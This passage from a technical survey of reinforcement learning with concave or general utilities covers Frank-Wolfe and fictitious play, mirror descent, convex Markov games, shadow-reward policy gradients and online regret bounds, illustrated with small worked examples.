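If F is strictly concave, the equilibrium distribution is unique. For goals such as state entropy, this is the distribution over states, and more than one policy may produce it. In the stay-or-switch world with long-run averages, for example, always switching and switching half the time both divide the crowd evenly.

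### Fictitious play is Frank-Wolfe

Fictitious play is a long-used method from game theory in which each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of past play. In a mean-field game, each round computes a best response to the average distribution so far, then adds the new policy's occupancy to the average. When the reward is ∇F, the best response solves the linear problem in Frank-Wolfe, and the averaging is the partial step. The exploration algorithm of Hazan and colleagues is therefore fictitious play with a constant step size.

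This equivalence lets a convergence rate for Frank-Wolfe carry over to the game. Let D be the diameter of the occupancy polytope, and suppose that the reward changes by at most β times the change in d. After T rounds with step size 2/(t + 1), the utility is within 2βD²/(T + 1) of its maximum, and

φ(π_T) ≤ 2βD²/√(T + 1) + 2βD²/(T + 1).

Earlier work had proved a rate of 1/T for an idealised version of fictitious play that updates continuously. Geist and colleagues believe theirs is the first rate for the version with separate rounds in a mean-field game. Their rate is 1/√T, as the earlier work conjectured. The conjecture covered all monotone games, but the theorem requires the reward to be a gradient and to change smoothly. Entropy must be smoothed to meet these requirements. The theorem's step size also gives recent best responses more weight than the plain average in fictitious play does.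 With plain averaging, the standard argument gives a bound on the utility gap that is weaker by a factor of log T.

Exploitability shrinks more slowly than the utility gap because it depends on the gradient. When the Frank-Wolfe run on the fork reached p = 4/7, its entropy was only 0.009 below the maximum, but its exploitability was 0.148. Exploitability is still a useful measure of progress. The maximum of F is usually unknown, but exploitability is known to be zero at the optimum, and for a concave F it is never smaller than the remaining utility gap. Computing it requires solving one extra planning problem.

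### Online mirror descent

Treating the problem as a game also lets a single agent with a concave goal use algorithms for mean-field games. Geist and colleagues try online mirror descent, which here updates the policy instead of the cost vector. Each iteration computes the action values q(s, a) of the current policy π under the reward ∇F(d_π) and adds α · q to a running total Q. The next policy chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).

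This requires only evaluating the current policy, whereas fictitious play requires finding an optimal one. It also produces a single policy without averaging occupancy measures.

On the fork with state entropy, each update multiplies the log-odds of going left by 1 − 9α. If 90 per cent of the crowd initially goes left and α = 0.01, the share going left falls to about 70 per cent after ten updates and 50.5 per cent after fifty, without the zigzag of Frank-Wolfe. But if α is above 2/9, each update overshoots an even split by more than the last. The convergence proof that Geist and colleagues cite covers an idealised version in continuous time, which avoids this problem.

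They compared the two algorithms in a gridworld of four connected rooms, with deterministic moves and a start in the upper-left corner. The agent knew the transition rule, so the tests measured computation and not learning from experience. Fictitious play ran for 300 iterations, and mirror descent, with α = 0.01, ran for about the same number of policy evaluations. There were four goals:

- maximising state entropy;
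- matching a target distribution made of separate squares, which no agent could match exactly;
- earning reward while avoiding costly states;
- bringing three different returns as close to 1 as possible.

Mirror descent improved the objective and reduced exploitability faster than fictitious play on all four tasks. On the entropy task, their final utilities were almost indistinguishable, but mirror descent covered the rooms more evenly and had much lower exploitability. In the task with costly states, which had several equilibria, fictitious play favoured one route because its best responses were deterministic, while mirror descent spread over several. Geist and colleagues plot these results without stating final scores and test only one small environment, so the experiments give some reason to try mirror descent but weaker evidence of how large its advantage is.

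### Limits of the crowd picture

This construction produces only potential games, which are games whose reward is the gradient of some function F. The second derivatives of F are symmetric, so one more agent in L must change the reward in R by the same amount as one more agent in R changes the reward in L. If three rooms form a circle and a crowd in each makes only the next room less pleasant, the reward isn't the gradient of any F. The transitions also can't depend on the crowd, which rules out traffic jams that slow everyone down.

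Even in a potential game, F can differ from the crowd's average reward. Suppose room L gives a reward of 1 − p when a share p of the crowd goes there, and room R gives none. More agents choose L as long as its reward is positive, so the equilibrium is p = 1 and everyone gets zero reward. This maximises the potential F = 0.9(p − p²/2), but the average reward, 0.9p(1 − p), is highest at p = 1/2.

The crowd is only a way to interpret one agent's occupancy measure. On the fork, a single agent enters one room and stays there, even though a crowd can fill both at once. The equivalence is about expected shares, so any one run may be unbalanced.

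### Inferring the reward behind a concave goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. A reward usually counts as feasible if, in each state, no action has a higher value than the observed policy. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) shows that this test can exclude the true reward if the agent has a concave utility.

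Their example is a ship's captain who values three ports at 10, 5 and 1 and shark-infested waters at −100. A captain who never made mistakes would take a direct but dangerous route to the best port. This captain is tired, and departing from low-effort habits takes mental effort, which is modelled as a KL penalty. The captain therefore follows a noisy but safer route to the second-best port. Under the standard test, the captain's true values don't explain this route, no matter how many voyages we observe.

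Suppose an agent at the fork values room L at 1 and R at 0 and maximises the return plus state entropy. It goes left with probability 0.731. Standard inverse reinforcement learning rules out the true values because it assumes that an agent uses both actions only when they are equally good.

Çelikok and colleagues instead call a reward R(s, a, d) feasible if the observed policy has zero exploitability under it. Because maximisers and equilibria are equivalent, the gradient of the agent's true utility always passes this test. But the gradient combines what the agent values with the penalty for concentration or effort, and the test doesn't separate them. The test also checks R only at the observed distribution, so a reward of zero everywhere passes too. On the fork, we can recover the difference of 1 between the rooms only if we already know that the other part of the utility is entropy with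 weight 1.

Finding a feasible reward is itself a game, in which one side adjusts the reward's parameters to lower exploitability and the other looks for the best deviation. If the rewards are smooth and exploitability is convex in the parameters, such as when the reward is linear in them, an existing gradient method gets exploitability below ε in about 1/ε² iterations. The analysis assumes the agent's policy is known exactly. Çelikok and colleagues leave open how well the method works with finitely many observations, and they report no experiments.

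### Several real agents

When several actual agents share an environment, each agent's actions can change which states the others visit. In *Convex Markov Games*, Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2024) study the case in which each agent's utility is concave in its own occupancy measure. They prove that there is always a Nash equilibrium in which each agent follows a single, possibly stochastic policy rather than drawing one at random from several.

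The usual existence proof requires each agent's best responses to form a convex set. This set is convex when the best responses are represented as occupancy measures, but not when they are represented as policies. In the tree from the first section, two different policies each reach A, B and C equally often, but averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that doesn't. Gemp and colleagues avoid this problem by using a more general theorem, which requires only that the set can be shrunk continuously to a point.

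*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a simpler proof, which also allows utilities that are jointly concave in all the agents' occupancy measures. If the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary concave-utility problem. If every policy visits every state, an agent that can't gain from a small change to its policy can't gain from a large one either. Equilibria are therefore exactly the joint policies that don't change when every agent takes a gradient step and projects the result back onto the set of valid policies. This update is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

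Finding an equilibrium is harder than proving one exists, and is believed to be intractable in general even when rewards are linear. Gemp and colleagues use gradient descent to minimise an upper bound on exploitability, a method that requires known transitions and has no convergence guarantee. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they began with a penalty for departing from human players' behaviour and gradually removed it. The resulting policy earned each player 0.48, compared with 0.46 for the human policy. A player could gain at most 0.00014 by deviating from the resulting policy, compared with 0.47 for the human policy. In a simulated warehouse, a penalty on moving fast in a shared pick-up area reduced the use of the fast action there from 69 to 42 per cent.

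Their fairness test is less impressive. Two players must attend the same concert to earn anything, each prefers a different composer, and both pay a penalty if they attend one composer together more often than the other. In all ten runs, each player chose their favourite 60 per cent of the time. This is perfectly even, but it is also the well-known random equilibrium of the game without a penalty. The players went to different concerts 52 per cent of the time and earned 1.2 per round on average. Taking turns would have earned them 2.5 and been almost as even.

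Some special cases have stronger guarantees. For two players with opposed interests, *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) gives convergent methods in which the players alternate updates. For potential games, which include teams with a shared utility, Barakat and colleagues prove that simultaneous gradient steps reach an average exploitability of ε in about 1/ε² iterations. Without exact gradients, the agents need about 1/ε⁴ samples if a simulator can start from any state, or 1/ε⁵ if they can only run their current policies.

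Even for a team, an equilibrium may not be the best joint outcome. Suppose two agents each earn 2 per step when both are in room L, 1 when both are in room R, and nothing when they are apart. If both go to R, neither can gain by switching alone, although both would earn more in L. This can't happen in the mean-field game for a concave F, because every equilibrium of that game maximises F.

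## How do policy gradients work without a fixed reward?

Frank-Wolfe needs a planner that finds a nearly optimal policy for each new reward, and it returns a mixture of many policies. A policy gradient method instead improves a single policy in small steps. The policy depends on a parameter vector θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and each step moves θ in the direction that increases the objective fastest. The standard formula for this direction applies only to sums of rewards, but the chain rule extends it to any differentiable utility F.

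### The shadow reward

Let d_θ be the occupancy measure of the policy with parameters θ. For a fixed reward r, the gradient of the return is

∇_θ (r · d_θ) = Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) · ∇_θ d_θ(s, a).

For a utility F, the chain rule gives

∇_θ F(d_θ) = Σ_{s,a} [∂F/∂d(s, a)] · ∇_θ d_θ(s, a).

The two right-hand sides are equal if r is the gradient of F at the current occupancy measure. This gradient is the shadow reward, which some papers call a pseudo-reward. Each update recomputes the shadow reward and holds it fixed for one ordinary policy gradient step.

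The ordinary step uses the formula

∇_θ (r · d_θ) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) · Σ_{h≤t} ∇_θ log π_θ(a_h | s_h) ].

The probability of a path is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. The derivative of a product is the product times the sum of the derivatives of its factors' logarithms, which gives the inner sum. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own runs without knowing the transition probabilities.

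Suppose an agent on the fork goes left with probability p = 0.8 and wants to maximise state entropy. Rooms L and R have occupancies of 0.72 and 0.18, so their shadow rewards, −log d(s) − 1, are about −0.67 and 0.71. Raising p moves occupancy from R to L at a rate of 0.9, so the derivative of the entropy with respect to p is 0.9 · (−0.67 − 0.71), or about −1.25. Because the derivative is negative, the agent can increase the entropy by going left less often.

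If θ is the log-odds of going left, the derivative with respect to θ is −1.25 · p(1 − p), or about −0.20 at p = 0.8. After ten steps with a step size of 1, p has fallen from 0.8 to 0.54 and the entropy is within 0.003 nats of its maximum.

The shadow reward r must be held fixed during each gradient step. Suppose the goal is instead to match the state occupancy d_E of an expert who goes left 70 per cent of the time, with F = −‖d − d_E‖². A program that treats r · d as the objective and also differentiates r will settle at p = 0.6. With r fixed, the gradient is zero at p = 0.7, which matches the expert. For state entropy, differentiating r doesn't change the gradient, because the extra terms cancel when the occupancies sum to one.

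### How far can one step go?

The shadow reward predicts changes in F accurately only near the current policy. At p = 0.8, it predicts that switching to "always right" will raise the entropy by 1.00 nats, but the entropy falls by 0.45. A shorter move to p = 0.5 raises the entropy by 0.17, about half of the predicted 0.37.

Several popular algorithms already restrict the size of each step. One of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is an actor-critic method: an actor updates the policy while a critic estimates how good each action is under the current reward. Milosevic and Scherf show that such methods approximately perform mirror descent on the occupancy polytope, maximising

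∇F(d_k) · (d − d_k) − D(d ‖ d_k)/η,

where d_k is the current occupancy measure, D measures the distance from it, and η sets the step size. Only the gradient of F at d_k appears in this expression, so the same update works for linear and nonlinear utilities. They argue that a nonlinear utility therefore makes the problem no harder in kind for these algorithms, which have to settle for local improvements anyway when the policy is a neural network.

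That is convincing about the direction of each step. But the agent must estimate a shadow reward from its own behaviour, whereas the environment supplies an ordinary reward, and the critic must keep up as the shadow reward changes. Q-learning doesn't carry over directly, because it looks for the best policy under the current reward. On the fork at p = 0.8 that policy is "always right", which has the lowest possible entropy. Milosevic and Scherf leave open how to adapt Q-learning, along with the methods that need less experience because they reuse old data. Their one experiment uses a 5 × 5 gridworld, so it gives little evidence about deep networks.

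### The reward depends on an estimate

To compute a shadow reward, the agent must first estimate d, and errors in that estimate can bias the gradient even if they average out to zero. Suppose the agent at p = 0.8 makes ten runs. If one run goes right, the agent estimates the occupancy of R as 0.09, and if three do, as 0.27. These two estimates average to the true 0.18, but their negative logarithms average 1.86, compared with 1.71 at the true value. The estimated reward for R is therefore on average about 0.14 too high. There is also an 11 per cent chance that no run goes right, in which case the estimated reward for R is infinite without smoothing.

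Another bias arises when the agent uses the same runs to estimate both the reward and the gradient. For example, the objective F(d) = −Σ_s d(s)² also favours an even split, and its shadow reward is −2d(s). With one run, the agent sees only the room it entered and penalises that room. Its return under this reward is −1.64 whichever room it entered, so the expected gradient is zero. With n shared runs, the expected gradient is 1 − 1/n times the true gradient. Using separate runs for the two estimates removes this bias.

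### The variational policy gradient

Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid estimating d, because estimates of distributions over large spaces converge slowly. They replace F with its Fenchel conjugate, which for a concave function is F*(z) = min over d of [z · d − F(d)]. Their variational policy gradient theorem states that, for a concave and continuously differentiable F, the gradient ∇_θ F(d_θ) is the limit, as δ shrinks to zero, of the vector x that solves

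max over x of min over z of [ z · d_θ + δ · x · ∇_θ(z · d_θ) − F*(z) − (δ/2)‖x‖² ].

Here z is a trial reward, z · d_θ is its return, and ∇_θ(z · d_θ) is its ordinary policy gradient. The agent can estimate the return and the gradient from sampled runs for any z. It has to solve this saddle-point problem again for every gradient step, whereas the game with a cost player is a single saddle-point problem for the whole task.

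To see why it works, suppose θ moves by δx. To first order, the return under z is then the sum of the first two terms. Minimising over z recovers the utility at the shifted occupancy measure, which is about F(d_θ) + δ · x · ∇_θF(d_θ). The remaining problem is to maximise x · ∇_θF(d_θ) − ‖x‖²/2, and its solution is x = ∇_θF(d_θ). On the fork, with p as the parameter and p = 0.8, the expression to maximise is −1.25x − x²/2, which gives x = −1.25 as before. The minimising trial reward z approaches the shadow reward.

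The method avoids an explicit density estimate but still faces the underlying difficulty. If we replace the returns and their gradients with averages over n runs and solve the problem exactly, the best z is the gradient of F at the observed visit frequencies, which gives the same answer as putting those frequencies into the chain rule.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the gradient estimate falls as 1/n, apart from a term of order γ^K that comes from stopping runs after K steps. The number of states doesn't appear explicitly in the bound, but the bound holds only if the gradient of F is bounded and changes smoothly. Entropy meets these conditions only after smoothing, and smoothing makes the bound depend on the number of states, as it did for Frank-Wolfe.

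The experiments used Frozen Lake, a small gridworld in which falling into a hole ends the run. For exploration, imitation and constrained tasks, the estimated gradient eventually pointed in almost the same direction as a brute-force estimate. The policy trained to maximize entropy covered the lake better than random actions did. In a version with costly squares, stronger penalties reduced both the cost and the reward.

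### Hidden convexity

The utility usually isn't concave in θ, so gradient ascent, which only moves uphill, could get stuck at a local maximum. On the fork, state entropy plotted against θ, the log-odds of going left, is a bell-shaped curve. It flattens out on both sides but has only one peak, at θ = 0.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the problem's hidden convexity: F is concave in d even when it isn't concave in θ. Their theorem says that every stationary point, meaning a point where no small change in θ improves F to first order, is a global maximum. It assumes that F is concave and continuous and that the parametrisation meets three conditions:

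- Each θ in the allowed set gives a different d, and both the set of parameters and the set of resulting occupancy measures are closed and convex.
- The derivatives of d with respect to θ change smoothly.
- A small change in d requires only a proportionally small change in θ, by at most a factor ℓ.

The proof follows a straight line from the current d to the best one, d*. Because F is concave, going a fraction η of the way raises F by at least ηΔ, where Δ = F(d*) − F(d). By the first condition, each point on the line corresponds to some θ, and by the third, θ has to move by at most ηℓD to get there, where D is the diameter of the set of occupancy measures. So F rises at a rate of at least Δ/(ℓD) along some path from the current θ, which means θ can't be stationary unless Δ is zero.

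This also gives a convergence rate. Let L bound how fast the gradient in θ changes. With exact gradients and a step size of 1/L, moving a fraction η along the line shows that one step leaves a gap of at most (1 − η)Δ + Lη²ℓ²D². Choosing the best η and repeating the argument gives

gap after k steps ≤ 4Lℓ²D²/(k + 1).

When the objective is an ordinary return and the policy is a table of action probabilities, Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to lower the known bound on the number of iterations needed to reach error ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

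If F is strongly concave, meaning that −F is strongly convex, the gap shrinks exponentially. They conclude that a general utility can be easier to optimise than an ordinary return. However, state entropy isn't always strongly concave in d, since it can be flat in some directions, as in the stay-or-switch world.

The conditions hold when θ is a table of action probabilities and every state has some chance of being the starting state. If the agent never visited a state, changing its actions there would leave d unchanged, and the first condition would fail. A softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into probabilities, meets the conditions only if its scores are bounded. On the fork at p = 0.999, the derivative with respect to p is −6.2, but the derivative with respect to the log-odds is −0.006. A tiny change in d requires a large change in θ, so ℓ is very large and progress is slow.

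Neural networks generally fail the first condition, because many settings of the weights produce the same policy. A network may also be unable to represent some of the policies along the line to d*. The theorem therefore explains why gradient ascent works in small environments, but doesn't guarantee that a deep network will find the best policy.

### Fewer samples, more states

Later work returned to the chain rule. In 2021, Zhang, Ni and colleagues used it with occupancy measures estimated from sampled runs. They reduced the variance of the gradient estimate by reusing the previous estimate and correcting it for the latest change in the policy, which takes fewer runs than estimating the whole gradient again. In 2023, Barakat, Fatkhullin and He simplified this to a single loop with normalised steps. Others applied shadow rewards to actor-critic methods, including Zhang, Bedi and colleagues,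 who published a decentralised version for several agents in 2022.

These methods mostly count visits to each state-action pair, which is impractical in a large environment. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, fit a probability model with m parameters instead. The model could be a neural network that scores states, or a mixture of Gaussians if the states are continuous. Their algorithm, PG-OMA, repeats three steps:

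- Sample states from the current policy's occupancy measure and choose the model parameters that maximise the likelihood of the sample.
- Multiply the estimated state probabilities by the policy's known action probabilities, and compute the shadow reward from the result.
- Take an ordinary policy gradient step, using a separate batch of runs.

With n independent samples, the total absolute error in d is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. The constants are large, so for m = 100 and an error of 0.1, the bound requires about 4.3 million samples times a logarithmic factor. The bound assumes that the model can represent the true occupancy measure and that the training procedure finds the best fit.

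Maximum likelihood has a clear advantage over the squared-error fit that Barakat, Fatkhullin and He proposed for large environments. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million states, and a model assigns twice the correct probability to half of them and zero to the rest. The average squared error is only 10⁻¹², but the likelihood is zero if the sample includes any state to which the model assigns zero probability.

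The table compares the guarantees, ignoring logarithmic factors. The middle columns give the effort needed to reduce the gradient's norm to at most ε and, when F is concave, to come within ε of the best utility.

| Method | Small gradient | Near the maximum | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1/ε² | 1/ε | iterations with exact gradients |
| Variance reduction (2021, 2023) | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² | samples |
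| Squared-error fit (2023) | 1/ε⁴ | no guarantee | samples |
| Barakat and colleagues | m/ε⁴ | m/ε⁴ | samples |

PG-OMA's rate is worse in ε than variance reduction's, but the older bounds grow with the number of states. PG-OMA's error bound has a separate term for the error in d, which more iterations or more runs per gradient step will not remove. The guarantee of reaching the maximum requires a version of the one-to-one condition, which the researchers themselves call strong. The conference version of this work, *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), adds a proof for small environments. The proof uses gradient domination, which means that the size of the gradient limits how far the policy can be from optimal. The researchers suggest that this approach could extend to other parametrisations.

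The shadow reward for entropy can be inaccurate even when the total error in the occupancy estimate is small. If a state's true occupancy is one in a million and the model's estimate is one in a billion, the total error barely changes, but the reward for that state is too high by 6.9. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the gradient of F changes smoothly.

The researchers compared PG-OMA with counting on multi-agent gridworld tasks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 joint states. Counting did fairly well in the smallest setting, but PG-OMA was clearly better in the larger ones, over five random seeds. PG-OMA also beat counting on a continuous navigation task, where they divided the states into cells so that counting could be used. In a StarCraft battle between three units and four, counting was impractical, so they report results only for PG-OMA. They describe these tests as a proof of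 concept and don't claim state-of-the-art results.

All of these tasks involved learning from demonstrations. The method has not been tested on pure exploration at any of these scales. That would be a harder test because the model would have to estimate small probabilities across the whole environment, not just near an expert's path.

### Utilities chosen after training

A policy gradient method has to start again when the utility changes. Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to avoid this by learning a family of policies in advance from stored transitions without rewards. In one approach, forward-backward representations, a vector z labels each policy π_z, and two learned matrices approximate its occupancy measure from every starting pair:

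M_z ≈ A_zᵀ B.

The action values for any reward r are then A_zᵀ(Br). The matrix B compresses the reward into a short vector Br, and training makes π_z optimal for rewards that compress to z. Given a new reward, the agent computes z = Br and follows π_z.

This is enough for ordinary rewards, but the family may contain only deterministic policies. Bagatella and colleagues therefore add an action-entropy bonus during training. With this bonus, any policy that gives every action some probability is the unique optimum for some reward, as the section on fixed rewards showed. They prove that, with exact training and a large enough z, the family contains a policy arbitrarily close to optimal for any differentiable utility. After rescaling, z = 0 gives random actions, and the policies become nearly deterministic as the length of z approaches 1.

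The theorem doesn't specify which z to use for a nonlinear utility. In their small test environment, the researchers sample 1,024 vectors, estimate the occupancy measure of each vector's policy from the stored data, and keep the policy with the highest utility. This search doesn't need shadow rewards, but it still depends on good estimates of d.

That environment is like a fork with a continuum of rooms, where the agent picks a point on a plane and stays there. On pure exploration, the new method scored 0.90 with a separate generative model to estimate occupancy, compared with 0.37 for the version without the entropy bonus. Its score fell to 0.49 when it used only A and B for these estimates, so a large part of the gain depended on the generative model. On a constrained task, it averaged 0.65 ± 0.52 over only three seeds.

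Bagatella and colleagues also tested four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of movement tasks, with five seeds each. For the two-legged walker, state-action entropy rose from 9.86 to 18.01, but state entropy rose only from 12.56 to 13.97, so much of the first gain may come from more random actions. State entropy also improved for the cheetah and the quadruped, while the maze results overlapped. Random search might not work if covering the possible behaviours required a much longer z, and the researchers suggest that larger problems may need better search methods.

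### Utilities that may be wrong

A designer may also choose the wrong utility. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy against the worst cost function in a set:

min over θ of max over ξ of f_ξ(d_θ).

The adversary's variable ξ selects the cost function, whereas in the game with a cost player, all the cost vectors come from one known objective. The algorithm first adjusts ξ to increase the cost, then takes a policy gradient step with the shadow reward for that ξ, −∇f_ξ(d_θ). If f_ξ is strongly concave in ξ and the other smoothness conditions hold, each policy has a single worst ξ, which changes smoothly with the policy. The method then approaches a stationary point of the worst-case cost, though not necessarily a global minimum.

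Even simple goals can violate this condition. Suppose we know only that the expert on the fork goes left between 50 and 80 per cent of the time, and the cost is the squared distance from the expert. The best robust policy goes left 65 per cent of the time. The worst-case expert switches from 80 per cent just below that value to 50 per cent just above it, so the shadow reward changes direction abruptly at the solution and the policy can keep jumping back and forth. A second algorithm in the paper reduces this cycling by penalising large changes in both θ and ξ. Its convergence proof also assumes that the gradients point consistently towards some solution.

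In its test, the first algorithm fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, to be helpful while limiting harmful answers. The cost fell and then levelled off. However, this cost is linear in d for every ξ, so the test doesn't involve a nonlinear utility. The cost is also linear in ξ, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

The second algorithm was tested on a nonlinear utility, coverage of features that might change after training, in an environment with only 10 states and 5 actions. Both experiments measured whether training converged. Neither compared the robust policy with an ordinary one after the utility had changed, so the benefit of robust training for nonlinear utilities is still untested even in a small environment, let alone in a language model.

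## How fast can an agent learn a concave goal online?

For most of the methods so far, only the policy returned at the end of training counts. In online learning, what the agent does during training also counts, including the mistakes it makes while learning how the environment works. The usual measure is regret, the gap between what the agent achieved and what the best possible behaviour would have achieved. In the duality game, regret measured how well each player chose, but here it measures the agent's performance.

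### One unbroken stream

*Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) studies an agent that cannot restart. At each step t, it takes an action and receives a vector V_t of K outcomes, each between 0 and 1. After T steps, its score is g(V̄), where V̄ is the average of the T vectors and g is a known concave function. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities or the mean outcomes v(s, a).

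This covers many of the earlier goals. For state entropy, the vector has one entry per state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere. V̄ then gives the share of time the agent has spent in each state, and g is the entropy.

The regret after T steps is

Reg(T) = max over d of g( Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) · v(s, a) ) − g(V̄),

where d ranges over the solutions of the flow constraints for the long-run average. This is a gap between averages, so a good algorithm makes it shrink towards zero. It should be small at every T, because the agent doesn't know when the stream will end.

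Cheung assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time. The diameter D is again the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect. Then no algorithm's expected score can exceed the benchmark by more than a term of order D/T. An algorithm can exceed it slightly if the agent starts in a favorable state. For example, in a ring of ten states with a reward in only one of them, an agent that starts in that state has an average reward of 1 after its first step, although the long-run average is 0.1.

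### Why switching is costly

Suppose rooms L and R are joined by a corridor that takes ten steps to cross. Each step in L gives the outcome (1, 0), each step in R gives (0, 1), and each step in the corridor gives (0, 0). The goal is to maximize the smaller of the two components' averages over time. The benchmark is 0.5, which an agent would score if it spent half its time in each room and none in the corridor.

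The table shows the regret of an agent that starts in L and always stays the same number of steps before crossing.

| Steps per visit | Regret at step 10,000 | Highest regret from step 5,000 on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.104 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.500 |

Short visits waste time in the corridor, and long visits leave one room far behind in total time. An agent that knew the stream would end at step 10,000 could cross once, halfway through, but it would score very badly if the stream ended early. If the visits grow in proportion to √t, both losses shrink as 1/√t. Cheung proves that in some environments of this kind no agent can beat that rate at every T, even if it knows the transition probabilities. An ordinary reward doesn't create this trade-off, because the agent can travel once to the best part of the environment and stay there, losing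 only about D/T.

Stationary policies can't follow this schedule. A policy that leaves its current room with probability 0.01 at every step spends about 45.5 per cent of its time in each room, so its regret levels off at 0.045. With a probability of 0.001, the regret levels off at 0.005. Rarer switching lowers the final regret, but no stationary policy brings it to zero, and one that never leaves has a regret of 0.5.

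The formula that converts an occupancy measure into a policy also fails here. The ideal occupancy measure is half "stay in L" and half "stay in R", which the formula converts into a policy that always stays in its current state. If it starts in L, it never reaches R. The discounted flow constraints rule out this solution because they include the starting state. The problem also disappears if every stationary policy keeps returning to a single connected group of states, wherever it starts.

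### A threshold for switching

Cheung's algorithm, Toc-UCRL2, extends UCRL2, the optimistic planner from the duality game. It divides the stream into phases, which Cheung calls episodes although nothing restarts between them. Each phase has four steps:

1. From the visit counts, compute the ranges of transition probabilities and mean outcomes that are consistent with the data.
2. Set the reward for each state-action pair to ∇g(V̄) · v(s, a), using the most favourable v in its range.
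3. Find a nearly optimal stationary policy for this reward under the most favourable transition rule.
4. Follow that policy. After every step, measure how far the gradient has moved since the phase began, and add this distance to a running total. End the phase when the total exceeds a threshold Q, or when the visits to some state-action pair have doubled.

For general concave functions, other online learning rules can supply the reward in place of the gradient at V̄.

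Replacing the goal for the two rooms with the smooth function g(w) = 1 − ½ Σ_k (w_k − ½)² shows what the threshold does. The reward for a room is ½ minus its share so far, so the less-visited room has the higher reward. Starting from an even split at time t, n steps in L move the gradient by about 0.71n/t, and the running total of these movements is about 0.35n²/t. Cheung sets the threshold Q to the largest slope of g, which is about 0.71 here, so the phase ends after about √(2t) steps, or 141 steps at t = 10,000 and 1,414 at t = 1,000,000. The threshold therefore produces the square-root schedule without the agent needing to know the corridor's length.

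The algorithm fails if Q is zero or infinite. With Q = 0, it replans after every step and can react to every small imbalance, and Cheung proves that its regret need not shrink. With an infinite Q, only the doubling rule ends a phase, so the number of phases grows only with log T and the agent stays in one room for far too long.

### The regret bound

For a smooth g and Q = G, Cheung proves that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

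Reg(T) ≤ √(βG) · κ^{3/2} · D/√T + G · κ · D · √(ΓSA/T).

- G is the largest slope of g, and β limits how fast its gradient changes.
- κ is the length of a vector of K ones, which is √K for ordinary Euclidean length.
- D is the diameter, S the number of states and A the average number of actions per state.
- Γ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

The first term is the regret from balancing the outcomes. There are about √(βκT/Q) phases, and each adds at most κGD of regret from travel and κQ from acting on an outdated gradient. Dividing the total by T gives the first term. A threshold of Q = GD would balance these two sources of regret better, but the agent doesn't know D. The second term is the regret from learning the environment, which UCRL2 also incurs with an ordinary reward.

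If g has kinks, as the minimum of two averages does, its gradient can jump. Cheung then updates the reward by a slow form of gradient or mirror descent, which takes about T^{2/3} phases, and the regret falls only as 1/T^{1/3}. Entropy has the same rate because it needs smoothing, which must become weaker as T grows. The bound is D · S^{1/3}/T^{1/3} + D · √(ΓSA/T), so reaching an error of ε takes about D³S/ε³ steps when ε is small. The bound of Hazan and colleagues grows as 1/ε⁶, but it isn't directly comparable because they study discounted visits with restarts.

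A modified version of this approach also works when each action draws on several limited resources and the stream stops once any of them runs out. If the resource budgets grow in proportion to T, it loses at most about T^{2/3} in total reward, again ignoring the other factors.

### Episodes with changing goals

When the agent can restart, it no longer has to pay for travel between distant rooms. In 2020, Brantley and colleagues studied episodes with concave rewards and constraints. Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues (2025), in *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning*, allow the goal itself to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The agent chooses a policy, runs it for N steps, and only then learns the convex cost function F_t for that episode. Its regret over T episodes is

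R_T = Σ_t F_t(d_t) − min over d of Σ_t F_t(d),

where d_t is the expected occupancy measure of the policy in episode t. Unlike Cheung's regret, this is a running total, so a regret of √T means an average loss of 1/√T per episode.

Regret compares the agent with the best single policy in hindsight, not the best policy for each episode. Suppose the agent on the fork must match an expert who goes left 70 per cent of the time in odd episodes and 30 per cent in even ones. The best fixed policy goes left half the time and has a squared distance of 0.065 from the expert in every episode, so only the agent's squared distance beyond that counts as regret.

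The algorithm is a form of mirror descent. It estimates the transition probabilities from visit counts, computes the occupancy measure that the current policy would have under the estimate, and takes the gradient of F_t there. It then shifts the policy towards lower cost, penalizing large changes in the action probabilities. This update has a closed form, so the algorithm, unlike UCRL2, doesn't have to search over all plausible transition rules.

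Without further exploration, this method could get stuck. The agent's own visits correct its model wherever it goes, but a better policy might pass through places it never visits, where the model stays wrong. Moreno and colleagues therefore subtract a bonus from the cost of each state-action pair at step n of the episode, proportional to

(N − n)/√(number of earlier visits).

The factor N − n appears because an early mistake affects every remaining step. The bonus is large enough to cancel the possible error in the model's prediction for the better policy. An earlier algorithm from the same group had no bonus, and its guarantee held only if the agent knew the transitions except for some independent random noise.

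Moreno and colleagues prove a regret bound of about √T for their algorithm when the transitions are unknown. They assume that F_t is a sum of convex functions, one for each time step, with bounded slopes. This assumption covers a smoothed version of visitation entropy, but not the entropy of the visits averaged over the whole episode.

Their experiments tested the bonus with fixed goals in an 11 × 11 gridworld with four rooms. In one task, the agent had to reach a target while avoiding penalized squares. After 1,000 episodes, the algorithm with the bonus reached the target, but the earlier algorithm still did not. They didn't test goals that change between episodes.

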